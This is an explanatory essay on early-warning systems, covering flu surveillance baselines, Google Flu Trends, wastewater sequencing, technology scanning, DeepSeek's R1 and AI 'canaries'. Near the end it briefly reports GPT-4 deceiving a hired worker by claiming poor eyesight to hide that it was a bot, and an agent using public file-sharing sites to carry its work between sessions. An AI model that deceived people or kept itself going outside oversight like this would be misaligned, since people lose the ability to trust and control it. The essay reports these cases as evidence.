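To decide when flu activity is unusual, the CDC identifies quiet periods of two or more consecutive weeks, each with less than 2% of the season's positive laboratory tests. It averages the share of visits for flu-like illness over the quiet weeks of the last three seasons, then adds two standard deviations to allow for normal variation. For the 2025–26 season, this gave a national baseline of 3.1%. Regional baselines range from 2.0% in Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska to 4.5% in the region that includes New York and New Jersey, so a reading of 3% would be unusually high in Kansas but normal in New York.

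If the values for quiet weeks are normally distributed, about 2% of them will cross such a threshold by chance. With 30 quiet weeks a year, that is about two false alarms every three years. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but a real epidemic would take longer to detect. Requiring two weeks in a row above the threshold would also reduce false alarms, but it would add a week's delay.

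A flat threshold also works poorly for outbreaks at unusual times of year. The first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic peaked nationally at 2.7% of visits, which would be ordinary in January but was high for late April. Epidemiologists often use a seasonal baseline instead. They fit a smooth yearly wave to past data, a method called Serfling regression, and flag any week well above it.

### How much time earlier detection gains

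Early in an epidemic, infections tend to double at a steady rate. If a share p of the population is infected now and the doubling time is T, the share after t days is p × 2^(t/T). Setting this equal to a level of concern, L, and solving for t gives the time left:

t = T × log2(L ÷ p).

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the current level and the level of concern. Suppose an epidemic doubles every 3 days. A system that can detect it when 0.1% of people are infected will do so 3 × log2(10), or about 10, days earlier than a system that needs 1%. Another tenfold improvement, to 0.01%, gains another 10 days.

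Each day of reporting delay shortens this lead time by a day. If the more sensitive system takes 14 days to produce a result and the other takes one, the less sensitive system warns three days earlier. For a disease that doubles every 30 days, the more sensitive system would detect the outbreak 100 days earlier and, with the same reporting times, would still warn 87 days earlier. The faster an epidemic grows, the more reporting speed matters relative to sensitivity.

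The formula applies to anything that doubles at a steady rate, but epidemics slow down as people become immune or change their behaviour, so it can underestimate the time left. The result is also more sensitive to some errors than to others. If the true level of infection is twice the estimate, the warning time is one doubling time shorter, which is 3 days in this example, whereas if the true doubling time is half the estimate, the warning time is halved. The doubling time is often poorly known early in an outbreak.

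### Google's faster estimate

CDC's flu figures were typically one to two weeks old. Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to shorten that delay, on the theory that people with flu search for their symptoms and that Google could count the searches almost immediately. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi et al., 2009) described the method. The researchers took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and tested how closely each query's weekly frequency had followed CDC's figures between 2003 and 2007. They kept the best 45 and calculated what share of all searches these made up each week. They then used a simple linear model to convert that share into an estimate of visits for flu-like illness.

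The early estimates closely matched CDC's figures. Across nine regions, the average correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.90 for the years used to build the model and 0.97 for 42 later weeks that the team had set aside as a test.

The first pandemic in more than 40 years began a few months after Google Flu Trends launched. In late April 2009, health officials identified a new H1N1 virus in an outbreak in Queens, New York, and visits for flu-like illness jumped across much of the country within days. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found that Google's national estimates stayed below the normal baseline from May to August. In New York City, flu-like illness peaked at 14.3% of emergency visits, while Google's estimate for the state peaked at 1.4%. Google's estimates of illness above the seasonal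 baseline during the spring wave were a thirtieth to a fortieth of the official figures.

Yet the correlation with CDC's national data during that wave was still high (R² = 0.91). Correlation shows whether two lines rise and fall together, and it stays high even if one line barely moves. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a joint evaluation by Google and CDC staff, relied partly on correlations. Olson and colleagues write that it concluded the original model had "performed well prior to and during" the pandemic. They recommend judging such systems by whether they get the start, peak and total size of an epidemic right.

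Google rebuilt the model in September 2009, using data from the first 20 weeks of the pandemic and, according to Santillana and colleagues (2014), about 160 search terms. The new version followed the autumn wave closely at the national level but underestimated its size by about a quarter. It later overestimated flu activity. In the winter of 2012–13, it put the national peak at 10.6% of visits, compared with the official figure of 6.1%, and its estimate of the season's total excess illness was 2.7 times the official one. In both that winter and the previous one, it crossed the epidemic threshold eight weeks before the official data did, so it would have raised the alarm too early.

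Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, showed that the problem went beyond one bad winter. Between August 2011 and September 2013, Google's estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks. They then compared Google with a much simpler model, which used only CDC's older figures and the time of year:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Older CDC data and the season | 0.311 |
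| Both combined | 0.232 |

The simple model's average error was about a third smaller than Google's. Even three-week-old CDC data gave a better estimate of current flu levels than Google Flu Trends did, because flu levels usually change gradually. But a model that uses only past reports cannot detect a sudden outbreak until it appears in those reports. Google Flu Trends could in principle have detected one sooner, but it failed to do so in 2009.

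### Why the estimates went wrong

One cause was overfitting, or fitting a model so closely to past data that it picks up coincidences. Google had 50 million candidate queries but only 1,152 data points to match them to. The data covered four flu seasons, so any search that rose every winter could look like a sign of flu. Searches about high school basketball, for example, were among the 100 best matches, though not among the 45 that the model used. Lazer and colleagues argue that the developers should have seen such matches as a sign of overfitting. They call the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector", which would explain why it missed an epidemic in spring.

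The later overestimates need another explanation. A popular one was that alarming news stories led healthy people to search for flu. Olson and colleagues also think media coverage may have changed how people searched and when they sought care. But Lazer and colleagues point out that a panic in one winter cannot explain two years of high estimates, and that the 2009 version of the model had handled earlier flu scares.

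They think changes to Google's search engine are a likelier cause. In June 2011 Google announced that it was suggesting related searches, so someone who looked up flu might be prompted to look up flu treatments. In February 2012 it said it was listing possible diagnoses when people searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors. The model was built on the assumption that a given volume of searches always meant the same amount of illness, but Google's engineers were changing how much people searched.

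This is plausible, though the evidence is circumstantial. Google never published the search terms in the model, so nobody outside the company could check which ones had changed.

Whatever the cause, the errors were predictable. An estimate that was too high one week was likely to be too high the next. CDC's figures revealed each error within a few weeks, so Google could have subtracted the recent error from each new estimate.

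### What search data can add

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that critics judged Google too harshly. Most earlier studies compared its estimates with the CDC's final figures, but officials have to make decisions with the CDC's first figures, which are based on incomplete reports and can change for weeks or even months. A fair test would compare both the Google estimates and the CDC's first figures with the final ones.

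Google still did worse on this test. Excluding 2012–13, its mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, was about 2.5 times that of the CDC's first figures. But in the region that includes California, the two were almost equally inaccurate.

Kandula and Shaman then corrected each Google estimate using the previous three weeks of Google and CDC data. This reduced the error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, and made the estimates more accurate than CDC's first figures. Adding the corrected estimates to a forecasting model also improved its predictions of flu levels one to four weeks ahead in all but two regions. Kandula and Shaman did this after Google had ended the service in 2015, but for each week they used only data that would have been available at the time.

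Lazer and colleagues also found that combining Google and CDC data was the most accurate of the three methods they compared. Later systems build in this kind of correction. *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States* describes one, ARGO, which combines Google searches, electronic health records and past CDC figures, and reweights them as new data arrive. In retrospective tests, it outperformed both Google Flu Trends and a model based on past CDC figures alone.

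These results support using search data to supplement official surveillance, as Google originally intended, but not using it where no official surveillance exists, because the correction requires reliable figures for comparison. Faster medical reporting has also reduced the need for search data. New York City's emergency departments were already reporting flu-like illness with a delay of about a day, and Olson and colleagues found the departments' data as timely as Google's and more accurate.

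### Searching sewage for unknown viruses

Clinics may be slow to detect a new disease if it spreads for a long time without symptoms or if its symptoms resemble those of flu. Many wastewater programmes can detect infections before people see a doctor, but they mostly use PCR tests, which find only the viruses somebody has chosen to look for. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so in principle it can find any virus, including one nobody has seen before.

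Most of the genetic material in sewage comes from bacteria. In samples from CASPER, an American sequencing network, only about one sequence in 10,000 comes from a virus that infects humans (McLaren, 2026, *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*). Finding a rare virus therefore takes a great deal of sequencing.

In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) compared published measurements of each virus in sewage with local infection rates at the time. They then calculated what it would cost to collect 100 fragments of a new virus by the time a given share of the local population had caught it. The ranges below reflect results from different studies.

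| Type of virus and method | Yearly cost per site to detect by 1% infected | By 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, untargeted | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.91 million |
| Like SARS-CoV-2, untargeted | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $1.98 million to over $1 billion |
| Like SARS-CoV-2, enriched | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

Norovirus is cheaper to find because it spreads through faeces and is abundant in sewage. The wide ranges probably come from differences in sewers and laboratory methods, so better methods might greatly reduce the cost. Enrichment, which uses chemical probes to pull out chosen viruses, is far cheaper, but the probes in this case covered only about 40 known respiratory viruses, so the system may be less sensitive to an unexpected one.

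By the lowest untargeted estimate for a virus like SARS-CoV-2, detecting it at 0.01% instead of 1% would cost about $1.8 million more per site each year. If infections doubled every 3 days, the lead-time formula implies that this would gain about 20 days, but only if the outbreak reached a monitored site early. The percentages refer to the people served by that site's sewer, so a virus spreading elsewhere could infect many people before it arrived.

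Monitoring travellers is one way to improve the odds of early detection. *Pandemic monitoring with global aircraft-based wastewater surveillance networks* (St-Onge, Davis and colleagues, 2025) simulates a network of 20 airports around the world that test wastewater from arriving international flights. Northeastern Global News (2025), published by the university of one of the researchers, reports that such a network could have begun detecting the B.1.1.7 variant of SARS-CoV-2 up to two months earlier. Two months is the upper end of a simulated result, so typical gains would be smaller.

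Aircraft wastewater also contains less sewer bacteria than city sewage. McLaren and colleagues found that human viruses' share of the genetic material was about 13 times larger at Boston's airport than at a nearby treatment plant. They estimate that detecting SARS-CoV-2 when 1 person in 1,000 is infected takes about $75 of sequencing per airport sample, compared with about $1,000 for city sewage. These figures come from four days of samples at one airport. Fewer people also contribute to each airport sample. If 5,000 passengers contributed and 1 in 10,000 was infected, the sample would have a 61% chance of containing nothing from an infected person, in which case more sequencing could not detect the virus.

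*Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) reports CASPER's results from 1,206 samples taken at 27 sites serving 13 million people. Trends in the sequencing data matched those from targeted tests and clinics for SARS-CoV-2, influenza A and RSV, another common respiratory virus. SecureBio (2026), a non-profit that helps run CASPER, says the network once detected measles when there was a single case among more than a million people. CASPER has now detected measles 21 times, but nobody has yet counted the cases it missed, so its sensitivity to measles is still unknown.

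Unusual sequences also need interpretation. In November 2025 the network found mumps near an international airport, and the strain did not match those then circulating. It was a vaccine strain used outside the United States, probably from someone vaccinated shortly before flying. SecureBio now uses AI models to handle the clear-cut cases, which has cut human review by about 80%.

Speed is the next obstacle. As of March 2026, CASPER's fastest result had taken seven days from sample to notification, and a later SecureBio post gives the usual time as fourteen. The OpenAI Foundation has granted $17.2 million to cut this to three days and make other improvements. For an epidemic that doubles every three days, cutting the usual time by 11 days would help as much as making the system about 13 times more sensitive.

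Doctors may well notice a severe disease before sequencing detects it, because 0.01% of a city of 10 million is 1,000 infections. Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, modelled detection in a deployed military population and found that environmental sampling performed best for the original strain of SARS-CoV-2. Its advantage over waiting for symptoms shrank when the disease spread very easily or when few infections were asymptomatic.

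Health officials also need to know how to respond to a detection. Flu data feed into established routines, such as updating the vaccine. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) argues that officials must develop decision rules and response plans alongside new sequencing systems, or risk ending up with "an expensive data generator". An unfamiliar sequence in one city's sewage, for example, might justify more sampling and a check of local hospitals, but closing an airport would require much stronger evidence.

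## Scanning research papers and patents, and the surprise of DeepSeek

Governments that search the scientific literature for new technologies have much the same problem as analysts who search sewage for new viruses, because almost everything they collect is ordinary. Scopus, a large database of academic publications, holds nearly 2.9 million documents from 2018 alone. Few belong to fields that will matter to a government five years later, and nobody can read them all to find the ones that do.

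Australian and New Zealand agencies have shared a scanning service since 2004, according to the OECD's *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2021). Scanning teams have published many lists of promising technologies since then, but they have rarely checked how many of their choices were right.

### The steps of a scan

Most technology scans follow roughly the same steps:

1. Collect papers and patents, and often investment records and job advertisements. Papers usually come first, while patents and job advertisements suggest that somebody expects to make money.
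2. Use software to find technical terms, or clusters of papers that cite one another, that are growing unusually fast.
3. Ask experts to remove errors, passing fashions and old ideas with new names.
4. Rank what remains by how likely it is to matter and how much.
5. Report the result to somebody who can act on it.

In *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried this kind of scan on the US Defense Department's research. They found the department's papers on a citation map of the world's literature, then used data about the clusters containing those papers to pick out the most interesting clusters. They say that data alone cannot predict scientific revolutions, though it can help an organisation stay current. Starting from an organisation's own papers also makes the scan less likely to find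 a field the organisation has ignored.

The second step can produce false patterns. In *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015) warn that apparent emergence may be an artefact of the analyst's choice of model. A cluster that goes from 5 papers to 7 has grown by 40%, but two extra papers are very weak evidence of a trend.

### FUSE and the problem of keeping score

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE), a programme to automate much of this work. The software was meant to read papers and patents in English and Chinese, flag emerging technologies and give analysts the evidence for each one. IARPA hired teams from BAE Systems, Raytheon, SRI International and Columbia University. GovLoop's *Intel community operative builds electronic crystal ball* reports that the teams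 began with technologies that had already succeeded and checked whether decades of earlier documents contained signs of them.

*Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*, by Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues, describes ARBITER, the BAE team's system. ARBITER calculated more than 200 indicators for each technical term, such as how many inventors used the term and whether it appeared in a patent's legal claims. Some indicators relied on grammar. For instance, the phrase "we used X for" suggests that X is a working tool and no longer just an idea. A statistical model then combined 30 to 50 of these indicators to forecast how much more often people would use the term three years later.

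To test the system, the team gave it only documents from before a cut-off year and compared its forecasts with what happened afterwards. They measured precision, the share of flagged terms that took off, and recall, the share of terms taking off that it had flagged. Both were about 50% for English patents. For Chinese patents, precision was 61% and recall 47%. The team attributes the higher precision mostly to a larger share of Chinese terms taking off, which made any guess more likely to be right.

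The most useful indicators were also the most obvious. Terms that had recently spread quickly tended to keep spreading, while an inventor's citation record was of little use. Depending on recent growth is a weakness in a system meant to find weak signals. Using data up to 2007, ARBITER gave "RFID antenna" the highest score of ten computing terms and "quantum computing" a score of zero, because few patents had yet mentioned it. That may have been a fair forecast for 2010, the target year, but a government relying on it would have had no early notice of quantum computing. One individual indicator did pick out quantum computing, because more inventors were describing it as an invention than any of the other nine terms.

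FUSE ran until 2017. Its founding manager, Dewey Murdick, found that the main difficulty was deciding what would count as success. After consulting potential users, the programme settled on a minimum of 33% precision and 50% recall. Suppose 100 research topics are about to take off. A system that just meets this standard would correctly identify 50 of them, miss the other 50, and raise 100 false alarms.

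Weather forecasters summarize such results with the critical success index (CSI), which is the number of hits divided by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses. Here it is 50 ÷ (50 + 100 + 50), or 25%. The index leaves out the thousands of topics that the system correctly ignored, because counting them would make almost any detector of rare events look accurate.

### Forecasting which fields will grow

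Murdick later helped develop a simpler method and test it on a much larger scale. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*, used the citations between tens of millions of papers to divide them into about 100,000 research communities, then tried to predict which communities would grow exceptionally over three years.

They measured each community's share of all publications, so that the general growth of science would not count as growth in every field. Growth is calculated from the year in which that share had previously peaked:

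yearly growth = (share in target year ÷ share in peak year)^(1 ÷ years between them) − 1.

Growth above 8% a year counts as exceptional. A community at its peak today would need to increase its share by about 26% in three years. One that has shrunk since its peak must first regain its lost share, so recovering from a temporary dip does not count as exceptional growth.

The forecast is a weighted sum of four measures, each adjusted to a common scale:

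- how recently the community reached its peak (weight 0.292);
- how new its papers are (0.473);
- whether it has begun citing newer work than it used to (0.100);
- how many of its papers appeared in 250 leading journals (0.113).

The researchers ranked the communities by score and compared the top of the list with the outcomes. The results below are for 2014 forecasts of communities with at least 20 papers that year. "Civics" covers politics, law, economics and management.

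| Field | Base rate of exceptional growth | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied physics | 5.7% | 45.9% | 68.3% |
| Computing | 5.3% | 42.9% | 64.5% |
| Medicine | 2.1% | 35.4% | 51.3% |
| Engineering | 5.6% | 33.9% | 50.3% |
| Sustainability | 3.7% | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Civics | 3.5% | 19.7% | 29.7% |

The method met the FUSE standard in six of nine fields. In computing, a community on the list was about eight times as likely to grow exceptionally as one picked at random. Eight of the top ten computing forecasts were correct, including software-defined networks and the internet of things.

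These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. The researchers set the length of each list at one and a half times the number of communities that actually grew exceptionally, which a real forecaster could not know. They also chose the weights using data that included the 2014 forecasts, though this is probably a minor problem with only four weights and over 160,000 cases. Excluding small communities matters more for early warning, because a new field would first appear in the smallest ones. When the researchers included them, the method missed the 25% threshold in every year.

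CSET later put a similar four-factor model into its public Map of Science. According to ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, only about 10% of the clusters the model flagged went on to grow exceptionally. Slightly under 9% of all clusters in the data do so, so the model may have been little better than random choice.

CSET has replaced the model with a neural network that uses 141 features. Its developers report large improvements, but they tested it on unfamiliar clusters from the same years as the training data, so the results don't show whether it works in other years. If research habits change, as Google's search engine did, the network's accuracy could fall again. Its current forecasts run to 2028.

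A 10% hit rate can be useful if each alarm can be checked quickly. The staff of the American bomb detector coped with 111 false alarms because laboratory tests could settle each one within days or weeks. But no quick test can show whether a research field will grow, so an analyst with ten flagged clusters must either study all ten or wait three years.

### Choosing a fair comparison

Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, found no public programme or commercial provider that scores its own past lists. Klavans and colleagues published ten AI forecasts in 2020 and promised to score them once data through 2021 were available, but Gracia could not find the results.

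Gracia also shows how much our judgment of a hit rate depends on what we compare it with. The study counts a medical research topic as a success if the number of papers published on it each year at least triples in three years and reaches 100. About one topic in 70 does this. Gracia's detector chose 20 topics a year for six past years, and 85 of the 120 succeeded. The table compares this result with choosing at random.

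| How the 120 topics are chosen | Successes |
|---|---|
| At random from all topics | 1.8 |
| At random from the detector's shortlist | 26.7 |
| By the detector's ranking | 85 |

Shortlisting alone improves the hit rate about fifteenfold, and ranking the shortlist then roughly triples it. A seller who compared the 85 successes with the 1.8 would give an impressive figure, but it wouldn't show which part of the system was useful.

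Gracia's company owns the detector and has not published how it works. Gracia also developed it knowing which past topics had succeeded. The better test will come in 2029 and 2030, when Gracia will judge six lists of current topics. Digital fingerprints of the lists are stored in the Bitcoin blockchain, so anyone will be able to check that the lists haven't changed.

Lead time also depends on the measure. Gracia's detector dates the rise of sofosbuvir, a drug that cures hepatitis C, to July 2011, when only eight papers mentioned it. American regulators approved the drug 29 months later, but other ways of dating its rise reduce the lead to as little as seven months. Gracia chose this example because the drug was famous, so it doesn't show how much warning to expect in general.

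Language models have not solved the problem either. *BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI systems the names of 25 AI research topics that were well established by 2024, and asked them to identify the obscure problems and methods from which these topics had grown, using only evidence from before 2024. The best system scored 10.1% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The test is strict, since the answer key has only 66 entries and a sensible suggestion that isn't among them counts as wrong. But the systems were also told which topics had become important, which no real forecaster would know.

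All these tests except BackTrend measure growth in the use of words or in the number of papers, which is only loosely related to strategic importance. A fashionable topic can grow quickly without having any strategic effect, and a development that alters the course of a war can appear in only a few papers.

### What expert scans can show

Experts can judge importance, which publication counts don't measure, but their judgments are harder to test. In its 2026 review of 129 scanning exercises, the OECD identifies advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering as key technologies and calls for robust standards for scanning. Some of the review's material came from 64 public scans collected for Fraunhofer ISI's *Scan of scans*. Such a review can show governments how others scan and which technologies they watch, but agreement between scans is weak evidence that the scans are right,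 because they are seldom independent.

According to SwissCore's summary of the OECD's primer on strategic intelligence tools, all five tools help when a government is working out what it needs and setting objectives. When officials are designing a policy, foresight and technology assessment are more useful than horizon scanning or text mining. When they monitor the results, text mining and assessments that involve the public are particularly useful. This advice is sensible, but a tool that suits a task can still produce wrong results.

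A scan for the UN Environment Programme and the International Science Council aimed to identify which weak signals would set off others. In 2023, 790 people from 132 countries suggested early signs of change. The organisers reduced about 1,200 entries to 280 candidates, asked participants to rate them, and kept 20. In September 2024, 24 experts scored how each signal would affect every other, from −3 (strongly restricting) to +3 (strongly promoting), which required 380 scores.

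The organisers also counted indirect effects by multiplying the scores along each two-step path. If signal A promotes B with a score of 2, and B promotes C with a score of 3, the path adds 6 to A's influence on C. The most influential signal was policy decisions losing touch with scientific evidence.

This ranking shows what the experts believed about cause and effect. Statistical checks can show whether it is stable, but only later events could show whether it is correct, and the experts made no forecasts that could be scored. Some of the signals were also no longer weak, such as the rise of fossil-fuel subsidies, which had already reached a record $7 trillion in 2023.

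The think tank fp21, in *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, describes a report that found little evidence that foresight methods work, and says the field has shown little interest in finding out. But testing is possible. ForeST, an IARPA programme that built on FUSE, turned indicators from papers and patents into questions for a public forecasting tournament. Scanners can learn how often they are right once their questions have deadlines and definite answers.

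### What was public before DeepSeek's R1

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that works through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek reported results close to OpenAI's o1, then one of the best American models, and let anyone download R1 for free. Langan Riekhof and Lin call the release a strategic shock to American policymakers, because it overturned the assumption that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale.

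There had been reasons to doubt that assumption for years. When Klavans and colleagues listed ten AI research communities likely to grow quickly after 2018, a Chinese institution was the most active publisher in five of them and an American one in four. This was a count of papers, which says little about their quality, but DeepSeek itself later published much stronger evidence:

- **November 2023:** DeepSeek, which the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer had founded that year, released its first models, one for programming and one for general use.
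- **January and February 2024:** its researchers described a design that activates only part of a model for each word, and a cheaper form of training by trial and error. They later used both in R1.
- **May 2024:** the company released V2 and charged about $0.14 per million tokens (word fragments) of input. Larger Chinese firms soon cut their own prices.
- **August 2024:** its engineers published a description of a computing cluster with 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips.
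- **November 20, 2024:** it released a preview of R1, with scores close to those of OpenAI's preview of o1 on some mathematics tests.
- **December 26, 2024:** it released V3, the model on which R1 is based. The technical report put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million.

Specialists noticed DeepSeek early. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, wrote about V2 and its low prices in May 2024. In November the newsletter ChinaTalk published a translated interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and introduced the company as a leader in Chinese AI. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, praised V3 and its small budget on the day it came out. Someone who read these sources would have had about eight months' warning from V2, or two months' from the preview of R1.

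A topic-growth detector would probably not have helped, however. It might have flagged language models as a fast-growing field, but that was already well known by 2024. The surprise was that one company, DeepSeek, was catching up, and an analyst would have had to compare models and follow individual laboratories to learn that.

### The reaction and the misread cost

On January 27, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss for any company in American history. Many investors feared that if good models could be so cheap, AI companies would need far fewer chips. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. Within about two weeks, Italy's data-protection authority had moved to block the app, and Taiwan and Australia had barred it from government devices. These measures addressed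 the security of users' data, but not what China's progress meant for export controls or American AI policy.

Much of the alarm arose because many commentators misread the $5.6 million and compared the cost of one training run with American companies' entire AI budgets. DeepSeek had multiplied the 2.788 million chip-hours in V3's final training run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The company said plainly in its report that this excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out the extra training that turned V3 into R1 and the amount DeepSeek had paid for its chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers.

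Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that V3 was roughly what one would expect from the steady fall in training costs. He said it came close to American models seven to ten months older for much less money, but that the saving was far smaller than people had suggested. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei was arguing for export controls, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. But DeepSeek's own report states the limits of the $5.6 million figure.

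There is a strong case that investors overreacted. By July 2025 Nvidia was worth $4 trillion, more than before the crash, though share prices rise for many reasons. The cost figure had also been public for 32 days before the crash, so investors were responding to the sudden public attention it received after R1's success made it seem important, rather than to new information about costs.

A misread figure for DeepSeek's costs explains much of the fall in share prices, but not why anyone was surprised that a Chinese company could build a model close to the best American ones. Policymakers could have misjudged China's abilities however much DeepSeek had spent. The evidence of those abilities was in the models themselves, which anyone could download and test.

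### Collecting, interpreting and delivering

Langan Riekhof and Lin give two reasons why the policymakers were surprised. First, officials seldom talked to researchers in universities and industry, who had a more accurate picture of Chinese progress. Second, those who watched China assumed that better AI always required better chips, so they failed to imagine that Chinese engineers, cut off from the best chips by export controls, might design software around the weaknesses of the chips they had.

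If researchers understood the situation but officials never heard from them, the failure was in delivery. If the people advising officials had the same papers and drew the wrong conclusion, the failure was in interpretation, and more frequent meetings with those advisers would only have passed on the mistake. Langan Riekhof and Lin do not identify a warning that failed to reach an official, or one that an official read and dismissed. Records of what officials were told about V2 in mid-2024 would help show which explanation matters more.

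Failure to collect evidence played a smaller part in the surprise. DeepSeek published its methods and models, but outsiders had to guess how many chips it owned and how much it had spent in total. Those figures mattered for judging whether export controls were working. Reading more scientific papers would not have revealed them, though intelligence agencies might have been able to obtain them.

The earlier cases failed in different ways. Before the Soviet bomb test, American intelligence failed to collect direct evidence of new Soviet uranium mines and misinterpreted the calcium shipments. Before Pearl Harbor, secrecy kept information from reaching the people who needed it. An agency that blames every surprise on a lack of data will tend to buy more data, even when it has not understood or passed on what it already has.

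As with Pearl Harbor, hindsight makes DeepSeek's rise look more obvious than it was. Several other Chinese companies, including Zhipu, Moonshot and 01.AI, released models with impressive test scores in 2023 and 2024, so a specialist could reasonably have expected one of them to lead instead. But which company led hardly mattered for export policy. Officials could have tracked how many months the best Chinese model was behind the best American one, and decided in advance how small a gap would make them reconsider the policy.

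## Choosing AI warning signs in advance

Officials who decide in advance what evidence would change a policy cannot pick the evidence afterwards to suit the policy. They also leave a record, so others can count how many of their warning signs appeared and how many of those correctly signalled a risk.

Two groups have tried to write such lists for AI. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) looked for abilities that AI would have to gain before it could transform society. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, lists behaviours that could lead to people losing control of AI systems. A list of abilities should give more lead time than a list of behaviours, because a system must be able to do something harmful before it does it, but it should also give more false alarms,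 because many abilities never cause harm.

### A map of milestones

Cremer and Whittlestone wanted something more useful than surveys that ask when AI will reach some level of ability. Experts answer such questions with widely differing dates, and the answers don't reveal why they disagree or what would change their minds. Cremer and Whittlestone's method asks what would have to happen first. It has three steps:

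1. Researchers ask experts what today's AI systems cannot do, and turn each limitation into a milestone. They keep to what each expert knows: a machine-learning researcher describes the limits of the methods they use every day, while a psychologist names human abilities that machines lack.
2. The experts draw the milestones as a causal map. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A would allow progress on B. If they cannot agree, they vote.
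3. The experts look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, and for bottlenecks, which are the only way to reach some important later milestone. These are the canaries, named after the birds that coal miners used to detect poisonous air.

The choice of experts depends on the event. To find early signs that AI could manipulate voters, Cremer and Whittlestone would interview people who run online influence campaigns about what limits their success. The interviewees might say that targets stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Language researchers would then map the abilities that a more convincing bot needs, and might choose sentiment analysis, the detection of emotion in text, as a canary.

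Their other example is high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically useful work. Cremer had already interviewed 25 experts from fields including computer science and neuroscience about the obstacles to building it. To illustrate the method, Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves and suggested three canaries.

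One is the ability to break an input into separate, reusable parts. With this ability, a system that understands "the dog chased the cat" can also understand "the cat chased the dog". Arrows lead from it to grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.

Flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it, is also a canary. Arrows lead from it to continual learning, learning from changing data, and revising old interpretations when new information arrives.

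The remaining canary is the ability to use ideas not visible in a scene, such as number or another person's intentions. This ability depends on handling abstract concepts and leads to reasoning about cause and effect.

At least seven abilities depend on reusable parts: four directly, including flexible memory, and three more through flexible memory. If the arrow from reusable parts to flexible memory is wrong, the number falls to three, so one mistaken arrow can change which milestones look important.

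A canary's value also depends on what its arrows mean. If an arrow from A to B means that A is necessary for B, then B cannot arrive before A, although A may come decades earlier and look like a false alarm. If it means only that A helps, developers can reach B by another route and the canary may give no warning. Cremer and Whittlestone allow either meaning, so anyone using a map that mixes them would need to know which arrows are which before treating a canary's absence as reassuring.

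They accept that a wrong map could waste money and draw attention away from more important developments. It could also speed up AI research by showing which problems are worth solving. But they argue that the realistic alternative is scholars' own informal guesses, which would probably be wrong more often. They would rather monitor a few false canaries than miss a real one. This is reasonable when monitoring takes few resources, but less so if each canary leads to a public inquiry or a new rule.

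### The canaries five years later

By December 2026, AI systems had gained many of the abilities on the map. Grammar was one of the early ones, as language models were writing fluent text by 2020, before the paper appeared.

In early 2023, testers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount that the model hired a worker online to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model reasoned that it should hide this and claimed to have poor eyesight. It took account of what the worker believed, which is a fair example of using an idea that is not visible in the scene.

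Mathematical reasoning took longer. By 2025 models could solve olympiad problems at gold-medal standard, and they have gone much further since.

AI has only partly achieved flexible memory. Agents can save notes and reread them, and in one of the July 2026 incidents an agent used public file-sharing sites to carry its work between sessions. But commercial models generally don't update their own parameters as they work, so continual learning is still incomplete.

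Nobody can say when, or whether, AI learned to break inputs into reusable parts. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite research showing that neural networks pack several overlapping concepts into the same neurons, which looks like the opposite, though researchers disagree about how common this is. The arrows to grammar and mathematics could be right if the networks form separable parts in a way that is hard to see, but they are wrong if the networks learned grammar and mathematics without such parts.

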